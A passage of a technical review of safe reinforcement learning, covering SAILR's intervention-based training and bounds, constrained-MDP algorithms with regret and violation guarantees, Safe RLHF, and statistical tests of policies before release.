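Return to the learner that takes "fast" 1% of the time, with $\eta=0$ and $\tilde R=-1$. The best policy in the surrogate problem always takes "slow" and is worth 4.5. The learner is worth

$$0.99\times 4.5+0.01\times(-1)=4.445$$

so $\varepsilon$ is 0.055. The backup policy has no risk and the estimates are exact, so the theorem's bound on the risk is also 0.055. That is above the tolerance of 0.02, although the true risk is 0.00045. Lemma 12 gives 0.01 for the same policy, which is enough to show that it meets the requirement.

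The difference between 0.055 and 0.01 is the reward that the learner forgoes when an override ends the episode, 1% of 4.5. A larger penalty makes this part matter less:

| Penalty $\tilde R$ | Suboptimality $\varepsilon$ | Bound on the intervention probability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.046 | 0.46 |
| −1 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| −10 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| −100 | 1.045 | 0.01045 |

The actual intervention probability is 0.01 in every row. A large penalty therefore tightens the safety bound for a given policy, but it can also make learning harder, because a rare large penalty makes the return vary greatly between episodes, which makes the algorithm's estimates noisy.

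The suboptimality $\varepsilon$ also includes reward lost for reasons unrelated to safety. A robot that always takes "slow" but collects only half of the reward available there has a value of 2.25. Its $\varepsilon$ and the theorem's bound are then both 2.25, although it never has an accident. The theorem can therefore certify a safe learner only if it is also very good at its task.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of up to 1, values can reach 100. To keep the last term of the bound below 0.01, a learner in such a task would have to come within one ten-thousandth of the best value. The designer usually cannot check this because nobody knows the best value.

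*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) objects that SAILR's guarantee depends on overrides becoming rare as training goes on, and that the SAILR paper gives no formal conditions under which this happens. The objection is fair, because SAILR's theorem shows that a good solution of the surrogate problem gives a safe policy, but leaves finding that solution to the learning algorithm. SAILR's experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in small steps and isn't guaranteed to reach a given $\varepsilon$.

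SOOPER also ends training episodes when the backup policy takes over, but it trains in a learned simulation of the environment. When an episode ends this way, the learner's reward is a cautious estimate of what the backup policy would earn from that state, rather than a penalty. Under assumptions about the system's smoothness and the type of noise in it, SOOPER has a proven bound on the reward lost over the whole of training.

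This difference matters once the safeguard is removed. In the two-route example with a risk budget of 0.02, SOOPER would switch to "slow" whenever the learner proposed "fast". If the estimate is exact, the learner receives 4.5 whether it proposes "fast" or "slow", so training does not steer it away from "fast". This is harmless while the backup policy is in place, and the safety theorem of Wendl and colleagues applies to the learned policy and the backup together. But a policy that always proposed "fast" would have an accident on 5% of its trips if it ran alone. With SAILR's penalty, the learner would receive less for proposing "fast" than for proposing "slow".

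### The experiments

Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with three methods that work directly on the constrained problem, each with a tolerance of 0.01. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep every policy update within the constraint. Primal-dual optimisation subtracts a weighted penalty for expected cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. The third method adds to primal-dual optimisation a learned safety critic that filters out actions that look risky, as in the work of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. SAILR and primal-dual optimisation both used PPO, so the underlying algorithm cannot explain the difference between those two. The settings for all methods were tuned by hand.

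For the point robot, ten policies per method were trained from different random starting points. SAILR had three versions, one with neural networks that estimated the risk, one with a correct model of the robot, and one with a model that had half the true mass. All three beat every comparison method on reward and safety without the safeguard, and had fewer violations in training.

The half-cheetah's reward is its forward speed, and it has to keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. The experiment included eight trained policies per method. Without the safeguard, SAILR's policies earned about as much reward as CPO's, after far fewer violations in training. SAILR's policies trained with the planner as the backup policy were consistently safe without the safeguard, even when the planner's model used a mass of 12 instead of 14.

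Some of SAILR's advantage may come simply from using a penalty. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which methods that just penalize accidents found policies that satisfied the constraints and outperformed CPO. The SAILR experiments do not include PPO with a plain penalty for accidents, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the penalty and how much from the intervention rule.

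The one-step safeguard for the half-cheetah allowed no violations in training but still produced unsafe policies, which shows the role of the partial property. The safeguard used a correct model to predict the height of the body part after the proposed action, and ended the episode if the prediction was outside the range 0.4 to 0.9. But when the robot is already tipping over quickly, every action may lead out of this range at the next step, so the state has no permitted action. The learner can collect reward on the way to such a state and accept the penalty at the end, as in the corridor example. The penalty was only 0.1, and a robot running at a speed of 1 receives ten times that in reward in a single step.

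Wagener and colleagues had made the range narrower than the real one to avoid this, but that evidently didn't work. They also attribute the planner's success to the property, because the planner looks 16 steps ahead and can intervene while the robot can still be kept safe.

An experiment with different penalties supports this explanation. With the planner, any nonzero penalty was enough for the half-cheetah to learn to be safe by itself, as the theory predicts for a partial set. With the one-step safeguard, the penalty had to be relatively large. In all cases, larger penalties led to policies that were safer and became safe earlier in training, but earned less reward. With the planner, smaller penalties also led to more violations during training. The training bound is the same for every penalty, but it is only an upper limit. A learner penalized only slightly for an override probably takes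 more risks near the edge of what the rule permits.

As described earlier, SAILR did badly when it combined the plain 0-or-1 cost with faulty risk estimates. The constrained methods still earned high rewards in that experiment, but they committed many violations during training. Errors in the rule affect the deployed policy through the first term of Lemma 12, the risk of the shielded policy. A learner that never triggers an override can still cross the line if the rule misses the dangerous pushes.

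The surrogate problem may make this worse. The robot loses its later reward after either an override or an accident that the rule fails to prevent, but only the override adds the penalty of 2. So where the rule is wrong, the learner has a weaker incentive to avoid an accident than to avoid an override.

### The bounds at the settings used

The theorem's bound on risk gives no information about most of these policies, because the thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2 alone raise the training bound to 8 and 20, or to 0.89 and 0.95 in its tighter form. These figures exclude estimation errors, the backup policy's own risk and all of $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee would not be useful even for a perfect learner.

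The theorem's last term also assumes a penalty of −1. The experiments used −2 for the point robot, which makes the term $\varepsilon/2$, and −0.1 for the half-cheetah, which makes it $10\,\varepsilon$.

The bound could be useful only for the point robot with a correct model, because the threshold there was 0. The gradual cost starts 0.5 from the line. If each episode starts where the robot can brake without coming that close, the estimated risk starts at 0 and the rule prevents it from rising, so the shielded robot always stays at least 0.5 from the line. The gradual cost can push the estimates above $\gamma$, which the definition of admissibility forbids, but the proof uses that limit only to cap $\sigma$ and $\eta$.

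The remaining term, $\varepsilon/2$, is below the tolerance of 0.01 only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.02. A robot that circles the centre at a radius of 2 and a speed of 1.4 earns 0.7 per step, for a value of about 70, and the best policy is worth at least as much. The learner would therefore have to come within about 0.03% of the best value, and the experiments don't show that it did.

Both tasks also break the theorem's assumptions about reward, which should lie between 0 and 1. The point robot's reward is

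$$r=\frac{(\dot x,\dot y)\cdot(-y,x)}{1+\left|\,\lVert(x,y)\rVert-5\,\right|}$$

where $(x,y)$ is its position and $(\dot x,\dot y)$ its velocity. At the top speed of 2 on the circle of radius 5, this is 10 in the right direction and −10 in the wrong one. The half-cheetah's reward likewise becomes negative when it runs backwards.

Rewards above 1 can be handled by rescaling. Dividing all rewards and the penalty by 10 doesn't change the best policy, though it shrinks the point robot's penalty from −2 to −0.2. Negative rewards are a problem, because the proof that a near-optimal learner rarely triggers an override assumes that continuing never lowers the total reward. If every permitted course from some state earns −5 in total, the learner does better to propose a blocked action and take the −2 penalty. This is probably rare in trained policies, since the point robot can always brake and then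 earn 0 at every step. It could matter early in training, when a policy that moves the wrong way gains by ending the episode.

A designer can avoid the problem by adding a constant to the reward of every step before an override or accident, so that no reward is negative. But this changes the task, because the policy then gets more reward just for surviving longer.

The theorem also assumes that the robot receives zero reward after an accident. The reward formula gives positive values on both sides of the line, so this assumption holds only if the episode ends when the robot crosses it.

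In the abstract of *Research talk*, given at a Microsoft conference, Wagener (2021) describes the result as a policy "that can be deployed safely without intervention". For the half-cheetah, the evidence for this claim is eight simulated training runs per method. The theorem doesn't support the claim there, because its bound at those settings would hold for any policy.

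## Solving the constrained problem directly

An intervention rule can prevent the learner from reaching the best safe policy. In the two-route example with a tolerance of 0.02, a threshold low enough for SAILR's theorem leaves the learner with a reward of 4.5, compared with 6.3 for the best safe policy. Methods that follow Altman's book search for the best safe policy directly, without an intervention rule. They find it exactly when the problem is small and the transition probabilities are known. When the agent has to learn these probabilities, theorems bound how much reward it loses and how far it exceeds the safety limit. Many of these theorems apply to the average of all the policies tried in training, which can be safe even when the last policy is not.

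### A linear programme over state-action frequencies

A policy's value is not linear in its action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late state is a product of many of them. It is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the usual discount weights:

$$q(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

Reward and risk are then simple weighted sums:

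$$V=\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad \bar V=\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

Not every table of numbers $q$ belongs to a policy. The robot can act in a state only as often as it arrives there, so every state $s$ must satisfy

$$\sum_a q(s,a)=d_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a')$$

where $d_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. Maximising $V$ over all non-negative $q$ that satisfy these equations and the limit $\bar V\le\delta$ is a linear programme, for which standard solvers exist. The solution also gives the policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $q(s,a)/\sum_b q(s,b)$.

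In the two-route example, let $x$ be the frequency of "fast" at the fork. The equations fix all the other frequencies, and the programme becomes

$$\max_{0\le x\le1}\;4.5\,(1-x)+8.55\,x\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0.045\,x\le0.02$$

The solution is $x=0.444$, the same coin toss as before.

The programme has one variable for each state-action pair. If we divide each of the point robot's two coordinates and two velocities into 100 values, there are 100 million states. With 25 possible pushes, the programme has 2.5 billion variables.

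*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) extends the method to unknown transition probabilities, for episodes with a fixed number of steps $H$. Before each episode, the OptCMDP algorithm estimates the probabilities, rewards and costs from its data, with error margins. It then finds the best policy under the most favourable values within those margins. This optimism leads the robot to try actions on which it has little data, but it can also lead the robot to violate the limit, because the programme gives an untested action the lowest cost the data allow.

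Choosing the most favourable transition probabilities multiplies the number of variables by the number of states. OptCMDP-bonus needs less computation because it keeps the estimated probabilities and instead lowers the estimated costs of rarely tried actions. Efroni and colleagues still expect both programmes to need too much computation to be practical when there are many states, so they also analyse the Lagrangian method, which many practical algorithms use.

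### Putting a price on risk

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$, called the multiplier, for each unit of risk:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V^\pi-\lambda\left(\bar V^\pi-\delta\right)$$

For a fixed price, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can find the policy with the highest $L$ by using the reward $r-\lambda c$. After each round, the method raises the price if the policy exceeded the limit and lowers it otherwise:

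$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\left\{0,\;\lambda_k+\beta\left(\bar V^{\pi_k}-\delta\right)\right\}$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size. CISR, the method of Turchetta and colleagues, trains its students in a similar way.

At any price, the highest $L$ is at least the value of the best safe policy, because that policy pays nothing for exceeding the limit. The lowest of these maxima, over all prices, is therefore an upper bound on the best safe value. The difference between the two is the duality gap. In the two-route example, "slow" is worth 4.5 at any price and "fast" is worth $8.55-0.045\lambda$, before the constant term $\lambda\delta$. The highest $L$ is

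$$\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)=\begin{cases}8.55-0.025\,\lambda & \text{if }\lambda\le 90\\[2pt] 4.5+0.02\,\lambda & \text{if }\lambda\ge 90\end{cases}$$

This is lowest at $\lambda=90$, where it equals 6.3. The best safe policy also has a value of 6.3, so the gap is zero. Altman showed that the gap is zero for every CMDP with finitely many states and actions that has a safe policy, provided policies can choose actions at random. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the gap here is 1.8, the reward lost by always choosing "slow".

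Most results about this method also assume the Slater condition, which requires some policy to be strictly safe, with a risk below the limit. The distance between its risk and the limit is the slack. The condition keeps the correct price finite. Let $\pi_0$ be a strictly safe policy and $\lambda^*$ the correct price. Since no policy can have an $L$ above the best safe value $V^*$ at that price, we have $V^{\pi_0}+\lambda^*(\delta-\bar V^{\pi_0})\le V^*$, so

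$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{V^*-V^{\pi_0}}{\delta-\bar V^{\pi_0}}$$

For "slow", the bound is $1.8/0.02=90$, which equals the correct multiplier. Halving the slack would double the bound if the reward difference stayed the same. A tolerance of zero leaves no slack, so the bound does not apply.

### Why the last policy may be unsafe

A zero duality gap means that the method can find the correct multiplier, but a policy that is optimal for that multiplier may still be unsafe. At $\lambda=90$, both routes and every mixture of them have an $L$ of 6.3, so optimizing $L$ does not favor the safe mixture.

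With a step size $\beta$ of 100 and a starting price of 89.25, "fast" is slightly better, so the learner chooses it. Its risk of 0.045 exceeds the limit by 0.025, which raises the price by 2.5 to 91.75. Now "slow" is better, and its zero risk lowers the price by 2. After nine rounds, four with "fast" and five with "slow", the price is back at 89.25 and the cycle repeats. On average, the nine policies have a risk of 0.02 and a value of 6.3, the same as the best safe policy. But none of the nine is the best safe policy. Four have more than twice the permitted risk, and the other five earn 1.8 less reward than it does. Smaller steps keep the price closer to 90, but the learner still switches between the two routes.

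A designer can deploy the average by storing all nine policies and drawing one at random before every episode. The safety guarantee then holds over many draws. If a manufacturer instead draws once for each robot, the fleet as a whole still meets the limit, but about 44% of the robots always take the fast route and have an accident on 5% of their trips.

We can also combine the stored policies into one, but averaging their action probabilities can be dangerous. Suppose one policy enters a corridor and always brakes there. Another, untrained in the corridor, would accelerate into a wall there but never enters. Both policies are safe. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that enters the corridor half the time and accelerates in half of those cases, so it crashes in a quarter of all episodes. Averaging the frequencies $q$ avoids this because only the first policy acts in the corridor,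 so the combined policy always brakes there.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction for robots that have to balance several goals, such as speed and energy use. The algorithm returns a single policy built from the averaged frequencies. Risk is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the combined policy is safe if every policy in the average is safe. A neural-network policy for a large task has no table of frequencies, so developers can't easily combine policies this way. They usually deploy the last policy or one they saved during training, and a guarantee for the average does not cover either.

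Results on last-iterate convergence address this by proving that the latest policy itself approaches the best safe one. FlexDOME, an algorithm from *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026), achieves this by changing the Lagrangian in three ways. One is to add a small bonus for randomness, with weight $\tau$. In the two-route example with $\tau=0.1$, the learner takes "fast" with probability 0.61 when the Lagrange multiplier is 89 and 0.39 when it is 91. Without the bonus, the probability would drop from 1 to 0. The more gradual change allows the multiplier to settle.

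FlexDOME also adds a term that penalizes large values of the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, again with weight $\tau$. This makes the method more stable but leaves the multiplier too low, so training settles at a risk of $\delta+\tau\lambda$ instead of $\delta$. With $\tau=0.0001$ and a multiplier of about 90, the final risk is 0.029 instead of 0.02. FlexDOME corrects this by training against a stricter limit. In the example, a safety margin of 0.009 brings the risk back to 0.02.

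Zuo, Wang and He prove that, with suitable fixed settings, the latest policy eventually keeps risk within the true limit and earns a reward within a small error of the best. The number of episodes required grows with the fourth power of the inverse error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. In their experiments, on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode, FlexDOME stayed close to zero violation while the two comparison methods oscillated. But they divided the theoretical safety margin by 100,000 because the full margin would have made learning too cautious, so the experiments support the design without testing the settings for which the theorem holds.

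### Regret and cumulative violation

Regret measures how much reward the agent loses while learning. Over $K$ episodes, with policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, it is

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

If regret grows like $\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, so reducing it by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many episodes.

Researchers measure cumulative violation in two ways. The net version adds up all differences from the limit, so that safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, while the strict version adds up only the excesses:

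$$\text{net}=\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar V^{\pi_k}-\delta\right)\right]_+\qquad\qquad \text{strict}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\bar V^{\pi_k}-\delta\right]_+$$

Here $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the nine-round cycle, four rounds exceed the limit by 0.025 each, for a total of 0.1, and the five safe rounds, each 0.02 below the limit, cancel this exactly. After 9,000 episodes, the net violation is 0 and the strict violation is 100.

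Regret can cancel in the same way, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one. "Fast" earns 2.25 more than the best safe policy and "slow" earns 1.8 less, so the regret over the cycle is also 0. An algorithm that only alternates between the two routes has no net regret and no net violation. A strict version of regret, which counts only the losses, reaches 9,000 after the same 9,000 episodes.

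Efroni and colleagues prove bounds of order $\sqrt K$ on the strict measures for their linear programmes but only on the net measures for their Lagrangian algorithms. They believe this difference reflects how the Lagrangian method works, not just a weakness of their proof. The two-route cycle supports this view, because the strict measures there grow in proportion to the number of episodes. According to Zuo, Wang and He, earlier Lagrangian methods with last-iterate convergence have bounds of order $K^{0.93}$ and $K^{6/7}$ on both strict regret and strict violation. FlexDOME lowers the exponent for regret to $5/6$ and keeps the strict violation almost constant. This is still slow, because with an exponent of $5/6$, reducing the average loss by a factor of 10 takes a million times as many episodes.

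Other algorithms are designed for zero violation, meaning that every policy run during training meets the limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-LP, which achieves this if the designer supplies a strictly safe policy. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) makes this approach more efficient. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyzes how the loss depends on the supplied policy.

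The following table compares these results. The slack of the supplied policy is $m_0$, and the largest slack of any policy is $m^*$. The rates leave out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of states, actions and steps.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Regret | Violation in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programme | A safe policy exists | $\sqrt K$, strict | $\sqrt K$, strict |
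| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | A strictly safe policy exists | $\sqrt K$, net | $\sqrt K$, net |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy and its cost | $\sqrt K/m_0$ | 0 |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual | Only the cost of a strictly safe policy | $\sqrt K/m_0$, net | Constant, net |
| Bura and colleagues, DOPE | A strictly safe policy and its cost | $\sqrt K/m_0$ | 0 |
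| Zuo, Wang and He, FlexDOME | The size of the slack | $K^{5/6}$, strict | Almost constant, strict |
| Zuo and Stradi, MA-OPS | A strictly safe policy and a limit on its cost | $\sqrt K/m^*+1/(m_0m^*)$ | 0 |
| Zuo and colleagues, step-wise limits | A safe policy exists | $\sqrt K$, net | $\sqrt K$, strict |

All the bounds assume finitely many states and hold with high probability or for most runs of the algorithm. The violation in the last row grows much more slowly, like a power of $\log K$, if every action that breaks the cost limit exceeds it by at least a fixed amount. Actions that only just break the limit are the hardest to identify.

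"Zero violation" refers to the expected cost of each policy, so accidents within the permitted rate do not count as violations.

### What zero violation costs

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot guarantee that its first policy is safe. OptPess-LP therefore starts by running the supplied policy until it has enough data to show that other policies are safe too. From then on, it adds the error margin to its estimated costs and a bonus to its estimated rewards, and both additions are larger for unfamiliar actions. In each episode, it runs the policy with the highest raised reward estimate among those whose raised cost estimate is within the limit.

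Raising the costs keeps the robot safe but keeps it from exploring. Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and found that it chose the supplied policy for long stretches, so its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes. DOPE also raises the costs to keep every policy within the limit, but it encourages exploration by letting the planner assume the most favourable transition probabilities. DOPE did much better than OptPess-LP in their simulations, and its regret bound is smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of states.

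The bounds are still very large. Suppose a task has 100 states, five actions and ten steps per episode, with rewards of up to 1 per step, and the supplied policy has a slack of 0.01. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the main term in DOPE's bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about $5\times10^{12}$ episodes. For OptPess-LP, this takes about $5\times10^{14}$ episodes. Typical problems often need fewer episodes than worst-case bounds suggest, but a designer cannot use these bounds to decide when to stop training.

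The slack matters so much because it limits how often the robot can experiment. Zuo and Stradi analyse an algorithm called S-OPS, which tosses a weighted coin before each episode to decide between the supplied policy and a new one. Let $\bar V_0$ be the risk of the supplied policy and $w$ a cautious estimate of the new policy's risk. The algorithm runs the new policy with probability

$$\frac{\delta-\bar V_0}{w-\bar V_0}$$

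and the average risk then stays within $\delta$. With a limit of 0.02, a supplied policy with a risk of 0.005 and a new policy with an estimated risk of 0.5, the robot tries the new policy in about 3% of episodes. If the supplied policy has a risk of 0.019, the share falls to 0.2%.

The robot's risk is within the limit only when averaged over the coin toss. If the coin selects the new policy, the robot may have a 50% chance of an accident on that trip. A designer who cannot accept such trips needs a mechanism that intervenes during the episode, as SAILR does.

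The supplied policy resembles SAILR's backup policy, but it replaces whole episodes instead of single actions, so the designer needs to know only its total cost. However, it needs positive slack, whereas SAILR can meet its bound on training risk with a backup policy whose risk equals the tolerance, if the estimates are exact and $\eta$ is 0.

MA-OPS keeps a poor supplied policy from slowing learning forever. It first searches for a policy with more slack, staying within the limit throughout, and then uses that policy instead. It finds a policy with at least half the largest possible slack in a number of episodes that grows like $1/(m_0m^*)$. If $m_0$ is 0.001 and $m^*$ is 0.02, then after a million episodes the rate $\sqrt K/m_0$ gives a regret of 1,000,000 and the MA-OPS rate gives 100,000, ignoring all other factors. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with zero violation can have a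 better dependence on $K$ and the two slacks. Their results also hold when the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

If the designer cannot supply a safe policy, some unsafe training is unavoidable. Li and colleagues first run an estimation phase to find a strictly safe policy, and prove that the total violation in this phase stays below a constant. If the designer knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost, their method estimates the cost cautiously and still avoids all violations.

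A constant bound on violation can still be large. For OptPess-PrimalDual, the bound contains the number of states cubed and the inverse square of the slack. In the task with 100 states, it is above $10^{14}$, again ignoring constant factors and logarithms. The bound also covers only net violation. The algorithm tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time, so that overly cautious later episodes offset the unsafe early ones in the total, though they can't undo physical damage such as a broken robot.

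### How many episodes a finished policy needs

Regret and violation are measured over the whole of training, whereas sample complexity is the amount of data an algorithm needs before it can return a good policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, February 2026) distinguishes two goals. Both require the returned policy's reward to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe value. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy to exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, while strict feasibility allows no excess.

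Sharan Vaswani, Lin Yang and Csaba Szepesvári had answered the question in 2022 for a learner that can request a sample of any action in any state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) extend the answer to a learner that has to reach each state by acting. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out logarithms, the rates are:

| Result | Data | Goal | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and co-authors | Any state and action on request | Strict | $SA/\left((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2(m^*)^2\right)$ samples |
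| Liu, Li and Yang | Full episodes | Relaxed | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| Liu, Li and Yang | Full episodes | Strict | $SAH^5/\left(\varepsilon^2(m^*)^2\right)$ episodes |

The relaxed rate is the same as for a problem without a safety limit, so a constraint that the agent may slightly exceed adds almost no difficulty. The strict rate is higher by a factor of $H^2/(m^*)^2$, and the lower bound of Vaswani and co-authors implies that no algorithm can avoid this increase in the worst case.

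This factor is especially large when the limit applies to the probability of an accident. No policy has a risk below zero, so the slack can never exceed the tolerance $\delta$. With ten steps per episode and a tolerance of 0.02, strict feasibility takes at least 250,000 times as many episodes as relaxed feasibility. A designer might accept relaxed feasibility, but only with an $\varepsilon$ well below the tolerance. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the returned policy could have a risk of 0.03.

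Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies from training. The mixture is strictly feasible, but some of the policies in it may exceed the limit. The algorithm also requires the slack $m^*$ in advance, and it allows violations during training.

### Limiting the cost of each update

The algorithms above keep tables of states, so they cannot handle the half-cheetah, whose positions and speeds are continuous. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) works with neural networks, and SAILR matched its reward in that task. Joshua Achiam and co-authors introduced CPO in 2017 with a limit on the cost after each update. Efroni and colleagues describe it as a practical form of cautious exploration in which the current policy is the baseline for the next.

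CPO predicts the new policy's cost from data that the current policy collected. For each state in the data, it calculates how much would be added to the cost if the new policy took one step and the current policy took the rest. It accepts only policies whose predicted cost is within $\delta$ and whose action probabilities are close to the current policy's.

The prediction is wrong when the new policy visits different states. Suppose a car crashes if it accelerates at each of two successive steps, and the current policy accelerates with probability 0.1 each time. Without discounting, the crash risk is 0.01. An update raises both probabilities to 0.2. CPO predicts a risk of 0.03, because it adds up the effects of changing each step separately. The true risk is 0.04, because the car is now twice as likely to reach the second step at high speed. If the limit is 0.03, CPO accepts the update even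 though the new policy exceeds the limit.

The error is small if the policy changes little. Let $D$ be the largest permitted change, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities. Let $B$ be the largest average cost, in any state, that one step of the new policy adds or saves. The theorem for CPO is

$$\bar V^{\pi_{k+1}}\;\le\;\delta+\frac{\sqrt{2D}\,\gamma B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

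The excess does not build up over successive updates, because each update starts from a new measurement of the current policy's cost. But it can be large: with $\gamma=0.99$ and $D=0.01$, the last term is $1{,}400\,B$. Keeping that term below 0.01 would require that no single step change the expected cost by more than 0.000007 in any state. If $B$ is 0.1, $D$ would have to be about $5\times10^{-11}$, and training would make almost no progress.

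Practical versions of CPO can exceed even this bound, which assumes that CPO knows the exact cost and solves each update exactly. They estimate the cost from a limited number of episodes and replace the constraint with a linear approximation. If an update takes the policy over the limit, the next update is chosen only to reduce the cost. This often works, but by then the robot has already run an unsafe policy. The theorem also doesn't bound how much less reward the final policy earns than the best safe policy.

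Developers have also applied the Lagrangian method to language models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and co-authors used human judgements to train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. They then trained a language model to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness below a limit, adjusting the penalty on harmfulness during training. This is an expected-cost requirement, so very harmless answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. Xiyue Peng and co-authors call this "safety compensation" and propose penalising the excess for each prompt separately, much like the strict measure of violation. In 2025, Yaswanth Chittepu and co-authors added a test on separate data that a model must pass before the algorithm returns it. With a probability chosen by the developer, the test stops the algorithm from returning a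 model whose average harmfulness exceeds the limit. The guarantee still applies only to average harmfulness, as scored by the learned model, and does not limit the probability of a harmful answer to any particular prompt.

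## Testing the policy before release

SAILR's theorem rarely gives a developer a usable number for a neural-network policy, because nobody can measure the admissibility error $\sigma$ or the suboptimality $\varepsilon$.

A developer can avoid relying on these quantities by testing the finished policy and counting how often something goes wrong. The safeguard can stay on during the test, so the developer can bound the risk of running the policy without it before doing so.

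### Counting overrides

The developer first freezes the policy so that it stops learning, then runs it behind the safeguard for $N$ episodes. The frozen policy has to be the same one that will be released. If the policy picks actions at random during training but will always take its most likely action in deployment, it has to do so in the test too.

The test relies on the inequality behind Lemma 12, which Wagener and colleagues state as Lemma 11 for a fixed number of steps $h$:

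$$\Pr(\text{accident within }h\mid\pi)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{accident within }h\mid\pi')+\Pr(\text{override within }h\mid\pi')$$

Here $\pi'$ is the shielded version of the policy $\pi$. For each term on the right, a test episode counts as either clean or not clean.

A finite number of episodes gives only an estimate of each term, so the developer needs an upper confidence limit. At 95% confidence, this is a number calculated from the data that falls below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. It is easy to find when no override occurs. If the true override rate is $p$, the chance of $N$ episodes without an override is $(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.01$ and $N = 299$, this is just under 5%, so 299 episodes without an override support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. A rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 episodes. If $\zeta$ is the permitted chance of error, the limit after $N$ clean episodes is

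$$p_{\max}=1-\zeta^{1/N}$$

which is roughly $3/N$ for $\zeta = 0.05$.

If overrides do occur, the Clopper–Pearson limit takes them into account. It is the rate at which seeing so few overrides would have a probability of exactly $\zeta$. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use this limit to test policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot see. The table compares the episodes they need for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence with the number needed for 1% at 95%:

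| Failures seen | Episodes for 5% at 90% confidence | Episodes for 1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |
| 5 | 184 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 306 | 1,693 |

The shortest test, which requires 299 episodes without an override, is hard to pass. A policy with a true override rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, passes only 22% of the time. A policy needs a true rate of about 0.017% to pass 95% of the time. A developer who expects a few overrides should therefore plan a longer test from the start.

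This kind of test would probably have revealed that the half-cheetah policies trained with the one-step safeguard were unsafe without it. The inequality above implies that if a shielded policy never has an accident, its override rate is at least as high as its accident rate without the safeguard.

The safeguard used in the test can differ from the one used in training, because the inequality holds for any fixed intervention rule of this kind. A very cautious training rule would inflate the count with harmless overrides. A rule that intervenes only when full braking becomes necessary gives a lower count but leaves less room for error during the test.

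### Splitting the confidence

The inequality adds two rates, and the limit on each can be wrong. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of error, their sum is valid with at least 95% confidence, even if both come from the same episodes. To keep the sum below 1%, the developer could aim for a limit of 0.5% on each rate, which requires 736 episodes with no override and no accident.

Suppose instead that a test of 1,000 episodes contains three with an override and none with an accident. With a 2.5% chance of error for each upper limit, the limits are 0.87% for overrides and 0.37% for accidents, for a total of 1.24%. Allowing 4% for overrides and 1% for accidents raises the total to 1.27%, so this uneven split doesn't help.

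The reasoning behind the lemma also allows a single count that needs no split. Whenever the policy alone would have had an accident, the shielded run contains either the same accident or an earlier override:

$$\Pr(\text{accident within }h\mid\pi)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{accident or override within }h\mid\pi')$$

The developer counts an episode as failed if either event occurs and applies the whole 5% to that count. In the example, three failures in 1,000 episodes give a limit of 0.77%, and 299 episodes without a failure are again enough for a limit of 1%. The backup policy's behavior after an override no longer affects the result, although it still matters for the robot in the test.

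Two separate limits are useful when the developer has already bounded one of the terms. If a proof shows that the shielded policy cannot have an accident, the developer can use the whole 5% for the override rate.

### Why the best of many checkpoints needs a new test

Developers usually save many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints for 299 episodes each and releases one that had no overrides. If all 20 have a true override rate of 1%, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The released policy's clean record is then weak evidence that its override rate is low, because the developer chose the policy for that record.

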